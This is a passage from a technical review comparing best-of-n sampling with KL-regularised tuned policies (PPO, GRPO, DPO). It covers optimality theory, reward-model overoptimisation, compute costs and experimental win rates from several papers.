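Win rate depends on a response only through u, so Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, replace the reward with u. The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL then multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where best-of-n uses $nu^{n-1}$. A larger c means a stronger tilt. Their formulas for the optimum simplify to

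$$w=\frac{1}{1-e^{-c}}-\frac1c,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=cw-\log\frac{e^c-1}{c}$$

The optimal policy reaches an 80% win rate at a c of about 4.8, with a KL of 0.617 nats from the reference policy. Best-of-4 reaches the same win rate at 0.636 nats, about 3% more. At 0.636 nats, the optimal policy would win 80.4% of the time. The gap in win rate at equal KL is largest at n = 2, where best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy wins 67.6%. By n = 16, the KL at equal win rate is 1.835 nats for best-of-n and 1.833 for the optimal policy.

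Gui and colleagues assume that scores are continuous, which rules out ties, and that the same scores both select the best sample and judge the winner. Under those assumptions, best-of-n and the ideal tuned policy have practically the same win rate at equal KL, but best-of-n draws n samples per response and the tuned policy draws one. A tuned policy at a given KL therefore has at most about the win rate of best-of-n with $n = e^{\mathrm{KL}+1}$, which is 55 samples at 3 nats and 60,000 at 10 nats.

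The exchange rate can be much lower because training also changes things that don't affect the judge's verdict, such as the reminder in the South African example. In that example, the tuned policy is 0.99 nats from the reference policy, which allows an exchange rate of about 7, but best-of-4 already had a higher win rate than the tuned policy.

### Long responses

Yang and colleagues consider responses of length m and allow a KL of δ nats per token, or mδ for the whole response. If n is set to $e^{m\delta}$, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy goes to zero as m grows. The typical responses of the tilted policy together have a probability of about $e^{-m\delta}$ under the reference policy, so it takes about $e^{m\delta}$ draws to find one.

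The proof assumes that each token is independent of the ones before it and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for each token, which are both strong assumptions. It shows only that the total divergence between the two policies grows more slowly than the length, so the divergence can still keep growing. For short sequences the evidence is numerical. With randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

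*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) removes the first assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and the same limit holds at the same n. This roughly describes language models with a limited context. The reward must still be a sum of scores for short stretches of text. A penalty for repetition can take this form, but a reward model for human preferences scores the whole answer, and a contradiction between the first and last paragraphs doesn't show up in any short stretch.

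They also ask when best-of-n and tilting give exactly the same policy for a single output. Best-of-n multiplies probabilities by $nu^{n-1}$ and tilting multiplies them by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so the two agree only if the reward is a constant plus $\beta(n-1)\log u$. Such a reward has a maximum, and its distance below that maximum is exponentially distributed. Real outputs are discrete, so the policies can't be exactly equal, but the difference can be tiny. With 100 equally likely outputs, n = 10 and this reward, their approximation gives a difference of about 0.000016 nats.

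Balasundaram and Rameshwar describe best-of-n as computationally efficient because it only needs samples, while the tilted policy requires the reference policy's probabilities. But for a fixed KL per token, the n in their theorem grows exponentially with response length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 300-token response needs about 20 samples and a 1,000-token response about 22,000. Each sample is also longer, so total compute grows even faster than n.

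### Reward gain and the Jeffreys divergence

Win rate ignores how much better a response is. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the largest possible gain in average reward instead. For the tilted policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\right]$$

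The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. The proof starts from the log ratio for the tilted policy, log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z. Averaging this over responses from π* gives the first KL term, and averaging it over reference responses gives minus the second. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z, so the sum of the two KL terms equals the gain in reward divided by β.

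In the South African example, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 0.455, tilting raises the share of right answers from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.4. The two KL terms are 0.368 and 0.511 nats, and β times their sum equals the 0.4 gain. The tuned policy in the first section moved 0.99 nats to reach the same 90%, compared with 0.368 here.

The theorem holds for any language model and any reward, but it covers only the KL-regularised objective. Monteiro Paes and colleagues contrast it with earlier work, in which the gain appeared to grow with the square root of KL. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the theorem gives a gain of exactly σ√(2KL), so the two agree. With other distributions the curve has a different shape.

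The normal case also shows that whether best-of-n is nearly optimal depends on the measure. Best-of-16 raises the average reward by 1.77 standard deviations. The tilted policy at the same KL, 1.84 nats, raises it by 1.92, and best-of-n needs 23 samples to match that. Best-of-16 is within a fraction of a percentage point of the optimal win rate, but its gain in average reward is about 8% below the optimum. This shortfall shrinks slowly at high KL.

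Monteiro Paes and colleagues also rewrite the gain as a covariance between the reward and $e^{r/\beta}$ (divided by its average) under the reference policy. Developers can therefore estimate the limit before training by scoring samples from the reference policy. The estimate converges slowly when β is small, because a few rare, high-scoring responses dominate the average. With N samples, the estimated KL cannot exceed log N, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples. Estimating the limit at high KL therefore takes exponentially many samples too, but developers need to draw them only once per test prompt.

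### When the reward model is wrong

So far, the same scores have been used to select responses and to judge them. In practice, selection uses a proxy reward, and the theory has to account for the proxy's errors. The flawed reward model from the first section is a useful test case. It overrates confident wrong answers, which make up 5% of responses. Another 45% are ordinary wrong answers.

Sriraman and Block measure reward error on random pairs of reference responses. A reversed preference counts as 1, and a preference where there should be a tie counts as one half. The flawed model reverses 5% of pairs and prefers one response in another 4.5% that should be ties, for an error of 0.0725. It is right on more than 90% of pairs, so it looks accurate in an ordinary test.

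| Method | Win rate according to the reward model | Win rate according to the gold reward | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 73% | 64% | 77% |
| Best-of-16 | 85% | 47% | 44% |
| Random choice from the top 8 of 16 | 70% | 67% | 84% |

As n rises from 4 to 16, the reward model reports progress while the true win rate falls below 50%. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as probable as before, so it can make the reward model's errors at most N times as frequent. Sriraman and Block turn this into a bound on *regret*, the shortfall from some better comparison policy. Leaving out a constant factor, the regret in win rate is at most

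$$N\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon+\mathcal{E}_M(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

where ε is the pairwise error and π′ is the comparison policy. The second term measures how much of π′ lies beyond the reach of N samples. It is zero if π′ never makes a response more than M times as probable as the reference policy does. The tuned policy in the first section raises right answers with a reminder from 25% to 90%, a factor of 3.6, so a moderate N is enough to remove this term. The first term grows with N, and the best N balances the two.

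Sriraman and Block prove that, if no single response has positive probability, no other way of choosing among samples by their scores has a worst case better than best-of-n's by more than a logarithmic factor. They also show that, even with a perfect reward model, matching a policy that makes some responses M times as probable as the base model does can take on the order of M samples, up to logarithmic factors.

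An earlier paper, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), reached a less favourable conclusion. It measures regret in average true reward and reward error as a mean squared error, and constructs a case in which the regret of best-of-N is at least proportional to √N times the root-mean-square error. In this case, the reference policy gives a particular response with a probability of at least 3/N, so N draws include it more than 95% of the time. The error on such a rare response can be very large even when the average error is small, and for a given average error, the largest possible error on it grows with N.

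The disagreement comes from whether responses are judged by average reward or by win rate. A rare response that the reward model badly overrates can lower the average reward a lot, but it counts as at most one loss in the win rate each time it appears. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural measure because people's preferences come as comparisons, not as numbers. They add that the two measures agree when answers are either right or wrong, and that in the earlier paper's experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the more complicated method that paper proposed. Their case is persuasive for everyday helpfulness, but where a rare response can do serious harm, the size of the loss matters and the more pessimistic result is the relevant one.

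Sriraman and Block also propose a simple repair, drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M instead of the single best. The regret bound then depends on M and no longer worsens as N grows. In the example with the flaw, choosing at random from the top eight of sixteen gives the right answer 84% of the time with the same compute as best-of-16. With M fixed at 2, that rate approaches 90% as N grows. But M still needs tuning, and a developer who doesn't know about the flaw has no obvious reason to choose 2.

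*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies another softened version of best-of-N, which chooses among the N responses at random but favours high scores. Its regret bound for ordinary best-of-N doesn't grow with N. The bound uses the largest error on any response instead of the average error, and multiplies it by a factor that grows as top-scoring responses become rarer under the reference policy. In the flawed example, with scores between 0 and 1 and a largest error of 1, the bound is at least 5.9, while the regret can't exceed 1. The bound doesn't contradict the other results, because it can stay constant in N while actual performance keeps falling.

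Aminian and colleagues also tested the softened method with a 1-billion-parameter generator, reward models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a separate language model as judge. With the weaker reward model, performance fell at large N, and softening the choice made the drop smaller.

Reward errors affect tuned policies differently from best-of-n, which depends only on how the reward model ranks answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an error enters the tilted policy through $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, so the size of the error matters, and its effect grows exponentially as β falls. Suppose the flawed reward model gives ordinary wrong answers 0, right answers 1 and confident wrong answers 2. The ideal tuned policy is then right at most 62.5% of the time at any β, compared with 77% for best-of-4. If the confident wrong answers score 1.1 instead, the ranking and best-of-4's accuracy stay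 the same, but the best tuned policy does better than best-of-4, at about 86%.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from tuning on the average of k reward models shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, provided that the models' errors cancel out on average. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the models share, such as a preference for confident answers. Best-of-n would also have to run all k models on every candidate, while RLHF needs them only during training.

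### Equal KL is not equal compute

None of these theorems is stated in terms of FLOPs. Sriraman and Block come closest, but they measure efficiency by the number of samples and leave out the compute used for scoring.

Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses one at a time until one scores above a threshold. If the threshold accepts a share s of reference responses, the method needs 1/s draws on average, its win rate is 1 − s/2, and its KL is log(1/s). Sriraman and Block's repaired method approximates the same distribution, with s = 1/M. The table compares rewind-and-repeat with best-of-n and the ideal tuned policy, assuming no ties and a perfect reward model.

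| Win rate | Best-of-n: samples | Best-of-n: KL (nats) | Rewind-and-repeat: average samples | Rewind-and-repeat: KL (nats) | Ideal tuned policy: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.31 | 5 | 1.61 | 1.30 |
| 99% | 99 | 3.61 | 50 | 3.91 | 3.61 |

At high win rates, rewind-and-repeat needs about half as many samples as best-of-n, but it moves about 0.3 nats further from the reference policy. It also needs samples to find a suitable threshold for each prompt. Beirami and colleagues leave open which method gives the best combination of compute, reward and KL.

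The ideal tuned policy needs only one sample per response at any win rate, but developers must train it first. The PPO run in the section on compute breaks even with best-of-16 after 200,000 responses. By the same calculation, it breaks even after about 860,000 responses against best-of-4, about 3,100 against best-of-1,000 and about 52 against best-of-n at a KL of 10 nats. These figures assume that training takes the same compute however far the policy moves from the base model. They also assume that PPO reaches the optimum, which experiments would have to test. If the imitation were exact, distilling best-of-n would keep its win rate and KL, but it also requires training compute.

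## Experiments that compare reward at equal KL

In theory, an ideally tuned policy earns only slightly more reward than best-of-n at equal KL divergence from the reference policy. In practice, PPO earns clearly less than best-of-n at equal KL. Researchers found this with GPT-3 models in 2022 and with newer models in 2026, but they disagree about whether it matters.

The experiments all plot average reward against KL divergence. Best-of-n traces a curve as n rises, and a tuned policy traces one as training continues or as the KL penalty β changes.

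### Two laws of overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first systematic experiment of this kind, on models that are now old. Measuring overoptimisation takes so many preference labels that collecting them from people would be too expensive, so the experiment used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The prompts were general instructions, and the sample answers in the paper are mostly a sentence long.

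Best-of-n used a proxy reward model to choose from up to 60,000 responses per prompt. PPO was trained on rewards from the same proxies, mostly with default settings and without a KL penalty. The gold reward model scored the results of both methods.

One law fitted the best-of-n results and another fitted the PPO results. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence, and give R, the gain in gold score over the initial policy:

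$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the KL penalty, and they differ between the two methods. The α term is the gain from optimising the proxy, and the β term is the loss that eventually exceeds it. The second law can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Overoptimisation begins at the peak, where the slope is zero. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β, and PPO peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a gain of βd.

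As an invented example, suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.16 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.0. Best-of-16 gains 0.79. If a better proxy halves β, the peak moves to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. With a good reward model, a developer using best-of-n runs out of compute long before reaching the peak. This limit does not protect PPO, because sampling a response from a policy that has moved 25 nats takes no more compute than sampling one from any other policy.

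In the real data, β did fall smoothly as the proxy grew. For PPO, α stayed about the same at every proxy size. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and report that it predicted gold scores well when tested at n up to 60,000, about 10 nats. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one because it started from a higher gold score, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

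The paper links the two constants to two kinds of error. The first is noise. If the gold scores are normally distributed and the proxy score adds independent normal noise to them, the gold score rises by a fixed share of any rise in the proxy score, equal to the gold variance divided by the proxy variance. If the noise variance is a third of the gold variance, three quarters of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the second kind of error, which occurs on responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. An example is a proxy that has learned to favour longer answers and keeps doing so when the answers are already too long.

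One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and they used a proxy with 12 million parameters to select the answer. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the selected answer was about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the selected answer was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, which shows that the gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup can't capture differences between the gold labels and what people want.

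Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* to test whether combining several proxies reduces overoptimization. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold model 7 billion. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With 44-million-parameter proxies and n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

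However, with noisy labels the plain mean still overoptimised, while the other two rules did not. Averaging works if the models' errors cancel out, but five models trained on the same wrong labels probably share some errors. For PPO, the other two rules prevented overoptimisation when combined with a small KL penalty, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which reduced its performance. Scoring a token with five 44-million-parameter proxy reward models adds about 16% to the compute for generating it, but five 1.3-billion-parameter models add more than four times the generation compute.

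### PPO moves further for the same gain

The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. For PPO without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the policy the last one produced. Going from 2 to 8 nats therefore takes PPO about twice as many steps, while best-of-n needs about 8,100 samples per response instead of 19.

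PPO also needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to gain gold score and to start losing it, so best-of-n looks like a much better optimiser on a plot of gold score against KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar. PPO began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score later peaked higher than that of best-of-n.

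In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised PPO's proxy score at a given KL but not its gold score, so the extra proxy reward was not real improvement. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their hyperparameters. Coste and colleagues found that a small penalty did help when combined with an ensemble, which is a reason to take the warning seriously.

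PPO can reach a much larger KL than best-of-n. Coste and colleagues took best-of-n to 8.4 nats, and they cut off their PPO plots at 150 nats because a few runs went beyond that. They calculate KL differently for the two methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but no plausible correction closes a gap this large. Best-of-n would need more than $10^{65}$ samples to reach 150 nats.

### DPO against PPO

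*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of plot to compare tuned policies with one another. The model, GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), was fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews and had to continue a review in a positive tone from its first two to eight tokens. A ready-made sentiment classifier served as the gold reward, so the researchers could measure any policy's true reward exactly.

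The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with the classifier, giving six pairs per opening and 150,000 in total. DPO trained on the pairs directly. PPO used a reward model that was also built from GPT-2-large and trained on the same pairs. The experiment had 22 training runs, including DPO with four values of β from 0.05 to 5 and PPO with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured each policy's average classifier score and its KL from the reference policy.

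DPO had the highest reward at every KL. It even beat two versions of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores, one with the default settings of a public software library and one that Rafailov and colleagues had tuned further. DPO and PPO maximise the same objective, so with perfect optimisation they would lie on the same curve. Reward-model errors can't explain the gap, because these PPO versions trained on the true reward, so the likely cause is PPO's optimisation.

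The 22 runs do not include best-of-n, but theory gives a rough estimate of how it would compare. If the reference policy writes a positive continuation half of the time and the classifier marks each only as positive or negative, the numbers from the South African example apply. Best-of-4 would be positive 94% of the time at 0.46 nats, while PPO's lowest target was 3 nats. On a task this easy, the comparison mostly measures how far each training method moves the policy unnecessarily, which may not predict the ranking on harder tasks. Lambert's 2026 textbook describes DPO as having a lower ceiling than reinforcement learning methods.

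### Best-of-n against the theoretical limit

Neither of these experiments shows the largest possible reward gain at each KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues added a curve of this limit in May 2026, using their own theorem. They drew 10,000 responses per prompt from the reference policy, scored them, and calculated the limit for values of β from 0.01 to 10.

The experiment covered two tasks. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to provoke harmful responses. Both base models date from 2023, before the experiment. In each task, the reward model was the same size as the policy. It selected the best of up to 10,000 responses, provided the training reward for PPO and GRPO, and scored the results. The table shows each method's largest reward gain within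 the KL range covered by the estimated limit, which extends to 9.14 nats for BeaverTails and 7.96 for TL;DR.

| | BeaverTails: reward gain | Share of limit | TL;DR: reward gain | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

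Best-of-n lay on or near the limit at every KL, and PPO and GRPO lay well below it throughout.

Best-of-n and the limit agree at high KL partly because of how the limit is estimated. As β approaches zero, the estimate puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring of the 10,000 samples, so the estimated reward can't exceed that sample's score. The BeaverTails curve ends at 9.14 nats, almost at the estimator's cap of 9.21. Best-of-10,000 also returns the highest-scoring of 10,000 samples, so the two curves measure nearly the same thing at the right-hand edge of the plot.

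If the scores were normally distributed, the true limit at 9.14 nats would be about 11% above the reward of best-of-10,000, but the estimated limit is only 1.5% above it. The scores may have a ceiling that best-of-n has almost reached, or the estimate may be too low. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that small samples underestimate the limit at high KL, although the curves from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly overlap over most of the range. The finding is therefore well supported at moderate KL and less so at the highest KL values. If the estimate is too low, PPO and GRPO are even further below the true limit than they appear.

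The experiment leaves out DPO because DPO has no explicit reward model. This is a weak reason, because the experiment's reward model could have labelled pairs for DPO to train on, as the sentiment classifier did in 2023. DPO also had the best curve in that earlier experiment. The shortfall was therefore found only for PPO and GRPO, and it may not apply to every way of changing the weights.

### How much of the gap is weak tuning

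PPO has many settings, and a poorly chosen one can ruin a run. Monteiro Paes and colleagues publish the results of their whole search over these settings. On BeaverTails, the 13 PPO runs gained between 0.918 and 2.084. On TL;DR, the 15 runs gained between 0.011 and 0.214. The two best TL;DR runs were so noisy that the main plot shows the third best, which gained 0.187.

The spread is so wide that a longer search would probably have found a better PPO run, especially for summarisation. It also weakens any conclusions from a single PPO run on default settings, including those from the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues.

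GRPO's shortfall is harder to explain in this way. Its 13 runs on BeaverTails gained between 1.886 and 2.117, so the worst was within about 11% of the best, and the best was still 23% below the limit. Tuning appears to have reached a plateau, but the search varied the learning rate only from $2\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-7}$ and never changed the batch size, so better settings may lie outside it.

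Plotting intermediate checkpoints from training runs may also contribute. The limit consists of the best policy for each value of β. Each training run optimises for one β, and its checkpoints before convergence need not lie on that curve, whereas each n in best-of-n gives a finished policy. Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty raises the proxy score at a given KL is consistent with this explanation, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure the score that they optimise. A fairer test would train one run to convergence for each of several values of β and plot only the final policies.

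The 2023 sentiment experiment suggests that tuning alone doesn't close the gap. Rafailov and colleagues normalised PPO's rewards, adjusted its settings and gave it the true reward, but it still fell short of DPO. However, they were proposing DPO and had less reason to keep improving PPO. The evidence indicates that weak tuning explains much of the difference between one PPO run and another, and some of the gap to best-of-n. The GRPO plateau is the best evidence that a gap would remain with better tuning.

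### Whether KL is a common measure

Gao and colleagues (2022) and Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2026) both report that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n for the same reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is the wrong measure for comparing how much optimisation different methods have done. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the same finding to rank the methods, and call PPO and GRPO suboptimal.

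According to the 2022 paper, a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward, which adds KL without improving the policy or bringing it closer to overoptimisation. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. The South African example shows the first case, since most of the tuned policy's KL came from a reminder that the judge ignored. If KL measured the amount of optimisation, the PPO runs at 150 nats would have optimised about 18 times as hard as best-of-12,500, and nothing suggests that they did.

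This argument is convincing, but only about KL as a measure of optimisation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat KL as a penalty, as the RLHF objective does, so a policy that gets less reward than another at the same KL does worse on that objective. They can also prove a limit on how much reward a policy could get at a given KL. The plot is a good diagnostic for comparing training algorithms that pursue this objective, such as PPO, GRPO and DPO, because the distance below the limit is reward that better optimisation could recover.

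Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the usual reason for keeping KL low, which is to preserve the model's other abilities. Their experiments measure only reward and KL, so they don't test whether lower KL does this. KL on safety prompts can't show whether the tuned policy has become worse at arithmetic. It is also the same for a harmless reminder and a harmful loss of knowledge if they shift the probabilities equally. KL on the test prompts also doesn't reflect one advantage of best-of-n. Because best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged, a developer can switch it off for any prompt and get the reference policy back exactly.

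In the 2022 experiment, a better position on the plot did not always mean a better response. Best-of-n was far ahead of PPO on KL, but PPO reached a higher peak gold score when the two were compared by proxy score. The 2026 experiment couldn't have detected such a reversal because it used the same reward model for optimisation and evaluation.

In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with a new training algorithm, KLQ, on TL;DR and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The policy had 1 billion parameters, and the reward models were about the same size. The two algorithms had nearly the same reward at equal KL, and the differences looked like noise. But GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every KL penalty tested. Equal reward at equal KL therefore didn't guarantee equal quality, at least according to this judge. The test used only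 32 prompts per dataset and had wide confidence intervals, so it shows that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how common it is.

A reward-KL plot can show that PPO optimises its own objective poorly, but not whether best-of-n would serve users better, because that also depends on an independent judge's ratings and on the compute each method uses.

### Reward per nat and reward per FLOP

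These plots space each nat of KL equally, but each additional nat multiplies the compute for best-of-n by about 2.7. Nearly all the compute for the best-of-n curve therefore goes to its right-hand half.

The policy and reward model in the BeaverTails experiment each have 7 billion parameters, as in the running example in the section on compute. The table uses that example's lengths of 200 prompt tokens and 300 response tokens, with a shared prompt. Rewards between the published figures are estimates that assume normally distributed scores, scaled to match the published gain for best-of-10,000.

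| | KL (nats) | Reward gain, as a share of best-of-10,000 | Compute, as a multiple of one tuned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 46% | 26 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 65% | 160 |
| Best-of-400 | 4.99 | 77% | 640 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 84% | 1,600 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 8.21 | 100% | 16,000 |
| Best PPO run | up to 9.14 | 77% | 1 |
| Best GRPO run | up to 9.14 | 78% | 1 |

By this estimate, best-of-n needs about 400 samples to match the reward of the "suboptimal" tuned policies. If the scores level off near the top, as the comparison with the limit suggested they might, fewer samples would be enough. On TL;DR, the same calculation gives about 250 samples to match GRPO and about 40 to match PPO. Moving from best-of-400 to best-of-10,000 increases reward by about 30% but takes 25 times the compute.

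Measured GPU time shows the same imbalance. With a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, Coste and colleagues needed about 700 A100 hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or 42 minutes per prompt. That includes scoring by the gold model, which a real service would not do. A training run by Brown and colleagues, with a slightly smaller policy, took about 20 A100 hours, as much GPU time as best-of-12,500 on about 29 prompts.

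The PPO run in the section on compute, which trains on a million responses, breaks even with best-of-400 after about 7,800 responses if it succeeds on the first try. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed 13 runs to find their best PPO policy on BeaverTails, and 13 runs of a million responses each would break even after about 100,000 responses.

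## Experiments that compare win rates

If the selector and the judge used identical scores, best-of-64 would beat the reference policy 98.5% of the time. When OpenAI had people make that comparison in 2021, best-of-64 won 68% of the time. Tuned policies also fall far short of what theory allows, so theory isn't enough to determine which method people will prefer. The main trials on text date from 2021 to 2023, used models that developers have since replaced, and had conflicting results about which method wins.

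### Putting win rates on one scale

Most of these trials compare best-of-n and the tuned policy with a common opponent rather than with each other. The opponent may be the reference policy, an outside model or a human-written response, so win rates from different trials are not directly comparable.

The Bradley-Terry rule can roughly convert two methods' win rates against the same opponent into a win rate between them. A method that wins 68% of its comparisons has odds of 68 to 32, or 2.13, and one that wins 58% has odds of 1.38. The first should then beat the second with odds of 2.13/1.38, or 1.54, which is a win rate of 61%. The conversion assumes that preferences are consistent enough that the choice of opponent doesn't matter.

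Judges also make mistakes, which pulls every win rate toward 50%. If a judge picks the better response with probability p, a method that is better on a share w of prompts wins a share pw + (1 − p)(1 − w) of the comparisons.

### Best-of-64 against reinforcement learning

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model searched the web through a text-based browser, quoted passages, and wrote a paragraph-length answer that cited them. The reference policy was trained on about 6,000 human demonstrations. A reward model of the same size, 175 billion parameters, was trained on about 16,000 human comparisons. It selected the best-of-n answers and supplied the reward for PPO.

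Contractors preferred best-of-64 to the reference policy 68% of the time and the PPO policy to the reference 58% of the time, so best-of-64 would beat PPO in about 61% of direct comparisons. The PPO policy had moved about 12 nats from the reference. An ideal policy at that distance would match best-of-n with about 440,000 samples, but the PPO policy did worse than best-of-64, which moves at most 3.2 nats.

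Part of the shortfall from 98.5% comes from the judges' mistakes. The contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. If they are all equally accurate, each picks the better answer about 84% of the time, and no policy could have a higher win rate than that. Correcting for these mistakes raises best-of-64's win rate from 68% to about 77%, roughly what best-of-3 would achieve with a perfect selector. Most of the remaining gap must come from the reward model's choices.

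The browser probably helped best-of-64 too, because extra attempts could bring in new information, which they can't do in a task without a browser. Each attempt could take up to 100 browsing actions, so 64 attempts could take up to 6,400, and the reward model compared the answers after those searches. Nakano and colleagues list this as a possible explanation, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* also suggests that visiting more websites may have contributed.

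They also point out that the reward model's training data came mainly from the reference policy and best-of-n, which may have made the reward model easier for PPO to exploit. They add that PPO needs tuning while best-of-n doesn't. Tuning the reference policy's training time and sampling temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) also closed much of its initial gap with PPO.

Best-of-64 took slightly more than 64 times the compute of one PPO answer. The model starts each browsing step with a fresh context, so the attempts can share almost no computation. Scoring adds little compute because the reward model processes only the question, the answer and the quoted passages, once per attempt.

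Best-of-n would have needed far fewer than 64 samples to match PPO, roughly 4. If scores are roughly normal and preferences follow the average score, best-of-4 would have won about 58% of comparisons with the reference policy, the same as PPO. This estimate is rough, but OpenAI does report that best-of-4 gave a significant boost to human preferences.

OpenAI describes a way to estimate the whole curve of quality against n from one batch of samples. For example, four answers form six pairs, which can be used to estimate the average quality of best-of-2. The selector's first choice wins three of the pairs, its second choice wins two and its third choice wins one, so the estimate is the average of the judge's scores for those three answers, weighted 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. A batch of 64 answers gives an estimate for every n from 1 to 64. Nakano and colleagues drew such a curve using a second 175-billion-parameter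 reward model, trained on separate comparisons, as the judge. They found that it predicted human preferences well for best-of-n, but was a good predictor only where no reinforcement learning was involved.

A developer could also use the extra compute to run a larger model. Nakano and colleagues found three efficient combinations of model size and n at increasing compute budgets: best-of-4 with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 with 13 billion and best-of-64 with 175 billion. Doubling the policy's parameters raised its reward score by about 0.09, on a scale where a one-point lead means a 73% win rate. By the same normal approximation, going from one sample to two adds about 0.18, and going from 32 to 64 adds about 0.09. At around 64 samples, doubling the model's size and doubling n bring similar gains for similar compute.

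### Everyday instructions

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found the opposite ranking on ordinary requests, such as one for toys that encourage imaginative play. Their reference policy was LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. They initialized the reward model from this policy and trained it on human preferences between pairs of the policy's responses to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers then compared each method's responses, of at most 300 tokens, with those of OpenAI's Davinci003 on 805 test instructions.

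Dubois and colleagues also repeated the whole process using 13 prompts to commercial language models to simulate people. The last column of the table shows the human results after the odds conversion.

| Method | Win rate against Davinci003, people | Win rate against Davinci003, simulated | Implied win rate against the reference policy, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 44.3% | 36.7% | 50% |
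| Best-of-16 | 51% | not reported | 57% |
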